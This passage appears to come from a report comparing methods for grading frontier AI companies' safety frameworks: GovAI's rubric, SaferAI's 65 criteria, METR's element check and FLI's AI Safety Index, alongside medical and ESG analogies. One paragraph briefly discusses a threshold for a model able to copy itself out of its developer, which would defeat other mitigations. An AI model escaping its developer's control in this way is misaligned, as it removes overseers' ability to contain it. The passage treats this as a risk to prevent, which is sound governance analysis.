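Companies also make their frameworks less specific. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for automated AI research that mentioned doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", with no figure and no period. A grader should lower the transparency grade for this change even if Google DeepMind's internal tests stayed the same.

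### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric, which differ mainly in the evidence graders see and the time grading takes.

| Procedure | Cost | Evidence available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Lowest, though each response takes an expert some time | Public documents and the experts' own knowledge | Few responses, and a fixed questionnaire that misses context |
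| Delphi study | Higher, because it adds a workshop and a second round of grading | The same, plus the other experts' reasons | Experts drop out, or defer to prominent colleagues |
| Audit | Highest in time, and possibly in money | Confidential documents, interviews and site visits | The company does not cooperate, or interferes |

In a survey, independent experts from government, academia or civil society grade each framework on each criterion and may add their reasons. Alaga and colleagues would like more than 20 participants but doubt that this will often be possible, since few people have the expertise. They propose reporting the average grade for each criterion and, optionally, how the grades were spread. The report should include the spread because an average alone can mislead. If half of the experts give an A and the other half an F, the average lies between C and D, though no expert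 gave either grade.

A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The organisers then send everyone the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons, hold a workshop to discuss them, and let participants change their grades. They can choose to repeat this until the group agrees. Participants may change a grade because they learn of a clause they had missed or an argument they had not considered, or because a well-known expert in the workshop disagrees with them. It helps to publish the grades from before and after the workshop, so that readers can see how much the grades changed and ask why.

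Auditors can learn things that readers of the published text can't, by interviewing staff, looking at financial records and watching a safety test. This is especially useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Transparency depends on what outsiders can understand, so auditors should grade it from the public text before opening the confidential files. An auditor who has already read those files may find a vague clause clear.

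The company may also choose and pay the auditors, who will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The public might then see a grade of B for compliance without any of the evidence for it. A survey relies on less evidence, but readers can look at the same framework and disagree with the grade.

### What limits the rubric

Alaga and colleagues list six limitations. Three come from the rubric's reliance on judgement. The criteria are hard to measure objectively, graders need scarce expertise in AI safety and governance, and neighbouring tiers can be hard to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale. They regard the first as partly "a feature rather than a bug", because nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. That is a fair reason to keep the criteria broad, but it does not make the grades more consistent. They graded only hypothetical frameworks, so they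 have no data on how often two experts would give the same grade.

Graders can grade more consistently by agreeing on examples before they start. If everyone has seen why Amazon's clause gets a D for transparency and what a B would look like, they are more likely to grade the next vague threshold the same way. They should choose examples from the middle of the scale, where they are most likely to disagree.

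The remaining limitations concern the rubric's content. It contains no example commitments that a company with a poor grade could copy. Its list of criteria is probably incomplete, and it does not weight the criteria, although they are unlikely to be equally important.

An earlier set of criteria is more concrete about what companies should write. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), Titus proposes nine things that a framework should do:

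1. Cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including unknown future ones.
2. State how much risk the company accepts, in terms of likelihood and severity.
3. Define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible.
4. Describe the evaluation procedures in detail.
5. Commit in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold.
6. Choose mitigations that would in fact address the risks.
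7. Set up governance that ensures the company keeps its commitments.
8. Include a mechanism for regular updates.
9. Make most evaluation results and methods public for models above the lowest level of risk.

Titus compared the first Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks with these criteria but gave no scores. Most of the nine would also fit on a checklist, but the sixth would not. Titus's treatment of it shows how a careful reader grading credibility can find a flaw in a framework without inside information. OpenAI's highest threshold for autonomy included a model that could copy itself out of the company under current security. OpenAI allowed for a model reaching that threshold as long as mitigations brought the risk back down. Titus pointed out that a model able to escape would make the other mitigations useless, and concluded that OpenAI should not train or possess a model that came close. OpenAI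 has since replaced that framework.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues leave graders less discretion by splitting quality into 65 much narrower criteria. They group these under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, each worth a quarter of the total score. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues call this an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a much younger field.

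Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything the companies had published. They chose the narrower scope because they considered a framework a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. This scope also stops large companies from gaining an advantage by publishing more.

Each criterion has a short list of items to look for and a score on a seven-level scale. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. It gets 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The levels are closer together at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing absence from a bare mention takes more precision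 than separating frameworks in the middle. A passing reference scores only 10%, though a loose checklist would count the element as fully present.

Discretionary language lowers the score. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to decide, before a danger arises, what the company will do about it. Google DeepMind once wrote that it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. It now writes that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for monitoring safeguards partly for that reason.

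For some criteria, a company can earn marks in either of two ways. To score the security of model weights, for example, Stelling and colleagues combine how precisely the company defines its measures (60%) with the proof that they are sufficient (40%). They also score how well outsiders have verified the measures, and use that score instead if it is higher. This is sensible because a good external audit can give the public as much confidence as a detailed public description.

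Two researchers did the initial scoring, one for governance and the other for the remaining criteria, and two more then reviewed every score. Reviewing a score is quicker than scoring independently, but reviewers tend to stay close to the existing score. The published explanations are a stronger safeguard. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues give a score, their reasons, any relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, totaling more than 100,000 words. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Readers who suspect bias can compare the reasons for G42's scores with those for other companies.

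### Scoring capability thresholds

The criterion for capability thresholds has three parts. Stelling and colleagues call these thresholds "key risk indicators", meaning measurable signs of how high the risk is. Amazon's scores show how the parts work:

| Part | Weight | What the item list requires | Amazon's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in words | 45% | At least one for each area of risk, based on an analysis of how harm could occur, precise enough to give a clear signal, and matched to the company's tests | 25% |
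| Thresholds in numbers | 45% | At least one numerical threshold for each area of risk, with some credit for a measurable indicator that has no figure yet | 25% |
| Changes in the outside world | 10% | Signs of risk beyond the model's own abilities, such as more successful cyberattacks that use AI | 0% |

On the first part, Stelling and colleagues credit Amazon for setting one threshold for each area of risk. They would like several levels of severity and separate thresholds for different routes to harm, since CBRN covers four types of weapon. They also want the thresholds to match the tests Amazon runs.

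Amazon gives no number but gets 25% for numerical thresholds because it states that trials can measure uplift quantitatively. It loses the other 75% because it doesn't define "material". OpenAI does give a figure in one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Amazon scores zero on the last part because its thresholds refer only to what the model can do.

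With the published weights, Amazon's three scores average 22.5%, but Stelling and colleagues report 21%. Meta's scores of 50%, 0% and 25% average 25%, but they report 33%. Stelling and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies, which have little effect on the totals because the criterion accounts for just under 5% of a company's overall score. Even Meta's eight-point difference changes its total by less than half a point. Readers can find the discrepancies only because the component scores and weights are public, which is a good argument for publishing them.

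The small weight also means that a company's overall score rises little when it improves on this criterion. Suppose Amazon rewrote all its thresholds along the lines of the invented clause, and its scores for words and numbers rose to 50% and 75%. Its score on this criterion would rise from 22.5% to about 56%, but its overall score would rise by less than two percentage points. Someone who followed only the overall score would hardly notice that Amazon had fixed one of the vaguest parts of its framework.

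### When a graded scale still measures presence

Stelling and colleagues state that their scores measure the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could define its capability thresholds well enough to score highly but still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise an external audit and then hire auditors who lack the necessary expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say that detecting such problems would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

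The scale measures how fully and firmly a company has written about a subject, which is easy to miss because a score of 75% looks like a measure of quality. A company can score well on this scale with a bad threshold. If the invented clause said "fifty times as many" instead of "twice as many", the threshold would be just as precise and easy to measure, so its score for being numerical should stay the same, yet almost no model would ever reach it.

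The assessor breaks each element into items and gives partial credit for covering some of them, where METR would record only "present" or "absent". In this respect the method is a more detailed check for listed elements. The extra detail usefully distinguishes Amazon's undefined "material uplift" from a threshold that outsiders can apply. But adding more levels or items would not show whether the threshold is in the right place.

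The method does slightly more than the admission suggests, though. One criterion, which carries a little over 3% of the total, requires the company to justify that each threshold, together with its safeguards, keeps the remaining risk below the level the company has said it will accept. To score this, an assessor has to consider whether the justification is good, much as a GovAI grader would under credibility.

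Low scores are also more informative than high ones. A company that sets no threshold cannot have a good one, so Stelling and colleagues can reasonably conclude that a framework with a low score, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A high score does not show that the risk management is adequate, because someone still has to judge whether what the company has written down would work.

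This difficulty can still arise with GovAI's rubric. A hurried survey participant may give a long, well-organised framework a B for credibility without checking the argument that its thresholds would keep risk acceptable. But the rubric makes that argument part of the grade, so others can point out the mistake if a grader skips it.

### Combining the grades

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. Their example is a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else, which they say "would not be praiseworthy". If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, this framework averages about 3.6, between a C and a B. They also recognise that readers may average the grades themselves anyway, so it may be better to publish a sensible way of combining them.

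Stelling and colleagues use a weighted mean. Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Consider two invented frameworks with scores from 0 to 1:

| Framework | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

X ranks above Y if their scores are averaged, but below Y if the scores are multiplied. Averaging lets the company behind X make up for an ineffective framework by following it faithfully and documenting it well. When the scores are multiplied, the low score for effectiveness scales down everything else.

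Multiplying makes sense for effectiveness and adherence. Suppose the effectiveness score were the probability that the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and the adherence score were the probability that the company would follow such a framework. Their product, 0.18 for X and 0.36 for Y, would be the probability that both things happen, which is what the public cares about. The scores are not really probabilities, but the reasoning explains why good adherence should not compensate for a framework that doesn't work.

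Assurance works less well as a multiplier. Whether outsiders can verify a framework does not directly change how dangerous the company's models are, although scrutiny may make the company more careful. If scores were multiplied by assurance, a company that kept risk low but published nothing would score near zero. That is reasonable for a measure of how much confidence the public can have in the company, but wrong for an estimate of risk.

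Alaga and colleagues include weights in the formula they suggest:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

These weights cannot make one category count more than another or change how frameworks rank. Because the weighted category scores are multiplied together, every framework's score is multiplied by the same number, the product of the three weights. If effectiveness has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, X goes from 0.162 to 0.486 and Y from 0.216 to 0.648. X still has three quarters of Y's score, as it would with any other positive weights.

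An assessor who multiplies the category scores has to use exponents to make one category count for more. Squaring effectiveness gives X about 0.03 and Y about 0.13, so Y's score goes from a third higher than X's to four times as high. Squaring adherence and assurance instead gives X about 0.13 and Y about 0.08, which puts X ahead. An assessor who averages the scores can use ordinary weights. Y then overtakes X once effectiveness has more than about 43% of the weight, with the rest going to the other two categories.

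Multiplying grades also requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which letter grades do not have. For example, one framework might have an E and two As, and another three Cs. If the letters run from F = 0 to A = 5, the products are 25 and 27, so the framework with three Cs ranks higher. If they run from F = 1 to A = 6, the products are 72 and 64, so it ranks lower, even though the letter grades are the same. With a mean, the same shift adds one point to both scores and leaves the order unchanged.

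Multiplying scores also works badly for long lists of criteria, because a single zero makes the total zero. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study score 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so multiplying all 65 scores would have given every company a total of zero. Multiplication is therefore usable only for a few broad categories, after the assessor has combined the smaller criteria in some other way.

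If a single grade is unavoidable, the assessor can average the criteria but cap the overall grade at the grade for effectiveness. A framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would then get an F overall, whatever its other grades. A cap like this is easier to explain than a formula.

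## Whether the two methods agree, and which measures quality better

METR's element check and the graded scores from Stelling and colleagues cover the same twelve companies, so their results are directly comparable. The two methods rank the companies in much the same order, but the six companies that tie for first in the element check have graded scores ranging from 18% to 34%.

Both teams appear to have read the same documents, which is necessary for a fair comparison. Both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the second version of OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues scored xAI's framework of August 2025, and METR quotes wording that xAI introduced in that version. METR's index lists no updates during 2025 for the other eight frameworks.

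The results describe the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. SaferAI has also updated its ratings since then.

### The twelve companies side by side

The counts below are totals calculated from METR's table, because METR does not add up its entries or rank the companies. The percentages are Stelling and colleagues' published scores. The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it used the best-scoring provision from any company for each criterion.

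| Company | Elements present (of 9) | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
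| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 8.5 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 9 | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

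A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. If tied companies share the average of their ranks, the correlation between the counts and the overall scores is 0.89. Neither team calculated this figure. Like the other correlations between these two sets of results, it was calculated from the published tables.

Most of this agreement comes from the difference between the six frameworks that contain all nine elements and the six that do not. If METR had recorded only whether each framework was complete, the correlation would still be 0.85. Among the six incomplete frameworks, the correlation is 0.75. No correlation can be calculated among the six complete ones because they all have the same count, even though Anthropic's overall score is almost twice Microsoft's.

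A stricter reading of the elements would not bring the methods closer together. Four ticks depend on a lenient rule, two for halting development (Google DeepMind and NVIDIA) and two for accountability (Naver and NVIDIA). Removing them would lower the correlation slightly, to 0.86, mainly because NVIDIA would drop to last place in the element check while its graded score stayed close to the median.

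The count also correlates more strongly with some parts of the graded assessment than others, at 0.80 with the scores for risk treatment, 0.73 with risk analysis and evaluation, 0.59 with risk identification and 0.50 with risk governance. The contents of METR's list largely explain this pattern. Four of the nine elements (weight security, deployment mitigations, elicitation and the timing of tests) fall under Stelling and colleagues' category of risk treatment. Three more, the thresholds and the two halting conditions, fall under risk analysis. No element covers how a company identifies risks. Accountability and updating are the closest to governance, but METR found both in every framework, so they cannot affect how the frameworks rank by count.

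Checking only for listed elements can hide weaknesses in a framework. Microsoft's framework has all nine elements, but it ties with Naver and Cohere for the lowest score on risk identification, at 7%.

The two methods rank NVIDIA and Magic in opposite orders. Magic has seven elements and an overall score of 11%, while NVIDIA has five and scores 16%. NVIDIA lacks capability thresholds and a condition for halting deployment, which are arguably the core of a safety framework. It makes up for this on governance, where Stelling and colleagues credit its safety drills, its catalogue of hazards and its teams with authority to intervene. Someone who considers thresholds essential to a framework could reasonably prefer the element check's ranking.

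### The same tick for very different clauses

The two assessments differ more on individual elements than on how the companies rank. For six of METR's nine elements, Stelling and colleagues have one or more criteria on roughly the same subject.

| Element | Frameworks in which METR found it | Scores on the nearest criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | 7% to 49% |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 10% to 40% |
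| Model weight security | 11 | 0% to 74% |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Up to 100%, but seven companies at 10% or below |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Four companies at 50%, eight at 25% or below |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Up to 90%, but five companies at 0% |

Only five companies score above 10% on timing, so at least four of the nine companies with a tick score 10% or less. Anthropic gets 100% because it ties its tests both to fixed periods and to increases in computing power. Naver gets 90% for a similar rule, although its framework is among the weakest overall. A company that wanted to improve its own schedule could copy Naver's clause, but an element check would give it no reason to look at that clause.

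METR found accountability in every framework it examined. Stelling and colleagues divide the subject into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score for governance as a whole is 20%.

G42's and Cohere's frameworks each get one tick for accountability, but the clauses behind those ticks are very different. G42 sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board, names the four positions on it, and makes it responsible for investigating breaches. It also commits to annual external audits. Cohere's chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe, and the company promises to publish documentation for customers and the public. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scores 38% for governance, and Cohere scores 7%.

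Most of the frameworks leave out several parts of governance, including internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check how well a company controls its risks but are independent of the people who manage those risks. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere all score 0% on internal audit. Microsoft has the highest score, 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to "independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

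A zero means only that the framework does not mention internal auditors. The company may still have them, as large listed companies such as Amazon and Meta normally do, and those auditors may well look at AI. The score is still informative, because outsiders cannot hold a company to an audit it has not promised.

The narrow criteria also show where a company's governance is strong. OpenAI scores 0% for internal audit but 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and recommends what to do, and 90% for the board committee that can reverse management's decisions. It scores only 50% for the power to challenge management, because its leaders can decide without the advisory group. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted the same weakness and recommended removing the leaders' ability to override the group. Separate scores can show whether a committee is powerful or only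 well described, which a single tick for accountability cannot.

The graded scores are not always the better guide to quality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the highest score for halting development, 50%. Yet xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. Microsoft, G42 and Magic state that they will or must stop or pause in specified circumstances, but each scores 25% or less. They may have lost marks for something else, such as failing to say which safeguards would allow work to resume. Still, discretionary language is supposed to lower a score, and the quoted passages do not show why xAI scored higher. METR found no condition for halting development in xAI's framework, which seems the sounder judgement.

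Some other scores do not fit the published scale well. Naver gets 90% for board oversight, a level that stands for comprehensive detail, based on a line saying that the board or its risk committee makes the final decisions. xAI gets 0% for security measures, although it writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and a bare mention should earn 10%. These may be errors, but they are small and hardly change the totals. They show that grading still requires judgement even when quality is split into 65 criteria.

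### Which method registers a weaker text

If a method measures quality, its results should get worse when a company weakens its framework. Stelling and colleagues could test this twice, because Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the scoring.

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that would oversee the framework. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead. The company also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Because of these changes, Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's scores for threshold definitions, risk tolerance and advisory functions.

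xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI writes that it "may" give vetted outsiders access to unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, where the later text again has "may". These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

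METR's table shows none of this. Google DeepMind's framework was one of the three from which METR drew its list in 2024, and METR still found all nine elements in version 3.0. The result of an element check changes only when a company removes its last passage on a subject or stops meeting the assessor's rule for what counts. The graded scores change with smaller revisions, which is probably the best evidence for them from the frameworks themselves.

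However, the scores fell because the wording became weaker, which doesn't necessarily mean the companies became less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening its internal procedures, and that some original commitments may have been badly designed. They would like companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change fixes a bad commitment or weakens a good one.

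### How much room for improvement each method shows

Six frameworks already have every element on METR's list, so the companies behind them can't learn from it what to do next. By contrast, the highest overall score from Stelling and colleagues is 34%. Their peer ceiling, the score for an imagined framework whose provisions each already exist at some company, is 54%, three times the median. They therefore argue that low scores may reflect what companies have chosen to adopt more than what is feasible.

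The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is largest for governance, at 55 percentage points. A company could copy Microsoft's use of risk owners, G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's officer responsible for the framework and NVIDIA's safety drills. Other industries have used arrangements like these for decades, so companies seem to have little technical reason not to adopt them.

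For risk analysis and evaluation, even the peer ceiling is only 39%. No company states what probability of a given level of harm it would consider unacceptable. None scores above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. A company that copied its peers would therefore still score low. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting practices their peers already use, but that risk analysis needs new methods.

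The ceiling may overstate what companies could do now. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it tends to include any score that was too generous, perhaps including the 90% for Naver's board. The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria comes from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. Provisions from different companies might also conflict, for example if two bodies each had the final say on a release.

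The low percentages also depend on the benchmark. In the 2023 review of six companies against the UK government's 42 practices, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the lowest total was 48%, higher than any company's overall score from Stelling and colleagues. This does not necessarily mean that companies have become worse, because each percentage is relative to the list or rubric used.

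### Why graders disagree with one another

If two sets of graders rank the same companies differently, at least one set is not measuring quality, or the two sets mean different things by it. For example, Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a scorecard of what AI companies do about safety, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They read only the frameworks. Meta's is more explicit about how it models risks and monitors models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language. Stein-Perlman considers a wider range of company actions, including planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. A company can do this planning well without mentioning it in its framework.

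The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also depends on the weights, because their scores are so close. Meta scores higher on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, and Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment. Stelling and colleagues give each dimension a quarter of the total. If risk treatment counted for a third and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead. Nothing in their method justifies one weighting over the other, so the two companies are best regarded as tied.

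The *AI Safety Index* provides a third set of grades. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, and adds companies' survey answers. Five of the nine companies returned the survey for the July 2026 edition. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and they grade against absolute standards instead of comparing companies. The Institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall grade.

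| Company | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Safety-framework grade, December 2025 | Safety-framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The grades for safety frameworks are the ones to compare with the percentages. A company's framework accounts for only a sixth of its overall grade, which also covers matters such as users' privacy, military work and whistleblowing.

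In December 2025, close to the date of METR's table, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade. Its grades, which were averages of experts' letter grades, distinguished these three leaders no better than METR's ticks did. But they placed Meta a full letter below Google DeepMind, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the two almost equally.

Differences in scope cannot easily explain that gap. For this domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence but leaves the grading to a panel, so the panel was answering much the same questions about much the same texts. The remaining explanations are that the experts judged the clauses differently, weighted them differently, or let other knowledge influence their grades. There is some sign that other knowledge had an influence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published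 no framework, but they received slightly higher grades because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams.

The Institute's grades are not a fully independent check on SaferAI's scores, because the two share indicators and evidence. If SaferAI overlooked a clause or left out an important question, the panel could easily have made the same mistake. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and disagreement is more informative.

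Changes in the grades over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although in that period it replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a weaker one. One reviewer judged that this change had undermined safety frameworks in general. Other reviewers may have thought that the more detailed text made up for it. The panel also gained a new member. Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the grade rose because most experts thought the framework had improved or because the panel had changed.

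Even the published average can be confusing. The Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.28 in July 2026, but reported it as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The score is much closer to a C+, which is 2.3 on the Institute's scale, than to a C, which is 2.0.

Reviewers also disagreed about what to do when there was little evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the fact that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. An element check can settle such cases with a rule, such as not ticking an element when no passage covers it. Without a shared rule, reviewers on a panel will settle them in different ways.

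None of the three assessments includes a figure for how often independent graders agree. METR's two editions can be compared only with each other. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it left no record of how far apart the graders were at first. A difference of one or two percentage points, or a third of a letter grade, could therefore easily be noise.

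### What medicine and finance have found

Medical schools have directly compared checklists with broader ratings. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations where they interview an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure. An examiner can tick off actions on a checklist or grade a few broad qualities on a global rating scale. The checklist resembles an element check, and the global scale resembles GovAI's rubric.

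In a 1998 study by Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, expert examiners assessed surgical trainees using both checklists and global ratings. The global ratings were more consistent across exam stations, and there was stronger evidence that they measured skill. Giving examiners a checklist as well did not make their global ratings more reliable or valid.

A year later, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues published *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, a study in which 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each carried out two 15-minute interviews with actors. The experienced doctors scored highest on the global scale but significantly worse than both the students and the trainees on the checklist. A likely reason is that experts ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, while a checklist gives credit for every listed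 question asked.

The same could happen with safety frameworks. A company that understood its risks well might concentrate on two serious threats, leave out several standard headings, and score lower on the checklist as a result. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The high rank correlation suggests that, among the current twelve frameworks, those with more elements also tend to be more detailed. But the medical result shows that a checklist can rank the best candidates last, and the element count alone would not reveal the error.

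Later research still favors global scales, but less strongly. In 2015, Ilgen, Ma and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in which examiners had used both methods in simulated clinical tasks. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either method. The average reliability was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global scales, where 1 would be perfect. Global scales were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. The average correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.76, so people who scored higher on one usually scored higher on the other.

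This evidence counts against the common assumptions that a checklist automatically produces more agreement and that broad expert judgement is necessarily arbitrary. It supports using expert grades to distinguish good frameworks from very good ones.

But the examiners had advantages that a framework's graders lack. They watched people work, and they could usually check their ratings against other evidence of ability, such as years of training. A framework's graders read a company's description of how it intends to work. The closest equivalent to watching a doctor would be for an auditor to watch a company test a model and decide whether to release it.

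SaferAI's method is also closer to a detailed checklist than to the global ratings that did well in medicine. The *AI Safety Index* experts come closer to using a global scale, as would anyone applying GovAI's rubric. The medical studies therefore provide little evidence on whether SaferAI's 65 criteria measure quality better than METR's nine elements. They are more relevant to whether either list could replace an expert's overall judgement of a framework.

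Medical researchers have also tested numerical quality scores for reports of clinical trials. In *The hazards of scoring the quality of clinical trials for meta-analysis*, published in 1999, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues applied 25 scales to the same 17 trials comparing two kinds of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, then looked at which kind worked better in each group.

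The answer depended on the scale. With six of them, the newer drug was better only in the low-quality trials, and with seven, only in the high-quality trials. With the other twelve, trial quality made little difference. Total scores had no significant relationship with the trials' results. One component did have a significant relationship with them. When the people judging the outcome knew which drug a patient had received, the trials exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average.

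The practical lesson for an assessor of safety frameworks is to look at the most important components before the total score. Jüni and colleagues could identify the important component because they had the trials' results. Nobody has comparable data on which catastrophes frameworks have prevented or failed to prevent, so an assessor has to argue that a component is important instead of measuring its importance.

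Financial firms grade companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the ratings to decide what to buy. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these raters and found that the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. A company that did well with one rater often did badly with another, even though the raters were supposedly measuring the same thing.

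Berg and colleagues then traced the differences between raters to three sources. Measurement, meaning that raters looked at the same subject but used different indicators or judged it differently, accounted for 56% of the divergence. Scope, meaning that raters considered different subjects, accounted for 38%, and weights accounted for 6%. A rater's general opinion of a company also seemed to influence the scores it gave that company on particular subjects.

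These results suggest that scope may not explain every disagreement between graders of safety frameworks. It probably accounts for much of the gap between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI. But the different grades for Meta and Google DeepMind in the *AI Safety Index*, where the indicators were the same, look more like a difference in measurement. An expert who respects a company's research might also read its vague clauses generously, much as the ESG raters seem to have done.

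The percentages from finance do not apply to safety frameworks, because ESG raters cover thousands of companies and subjects as different as water use and labour relations, while graders of safety frameworks have at most a dozen documents on a single subject. These graders might agree more than ESG raters do because their task is narrower, or less because their field has fewer settled standards. A few experts could test this by grading the same frameworks independently and publishing their grades before discussing them.

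Even perfect agreement among graders would not show that good grades go with low risk. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 75% for its commitments to disclose risks publicly, one of the highest scores on that criterion. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a company normally publishes test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. An element check would also have credited xAI for that promise. To find out which method better predicts how a company behaves, researchers would have to record scores before a series of releases and then check what each company did.

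## How a company can satisfy an element list without substance

A company can write something about every item on a list and still be free to act as it would have without a framework. A careful reader can usually spot the wording that allows this, but can rarely tell from it why the company chose it. A clause may be vague because the company wants to avoid the commitment, because its lawyers worry about liability, or because it is unsure what the commitment should be.

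### Loose verbs and unmeasurable thresholds

METR recorded capability thresholds as present in xAI's final framework. In the passage METR quotes for that entry, xAI introduces thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. This language is discretionary because xAI could use none of them without breaking its word.

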